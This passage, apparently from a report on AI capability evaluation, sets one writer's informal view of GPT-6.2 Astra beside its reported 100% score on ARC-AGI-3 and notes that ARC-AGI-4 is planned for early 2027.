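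The evidence from less well-defined work is mostly informal. In early December, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical uses, and wrote in *AI #197* that he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one writer's impression of a model that had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider's system. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.
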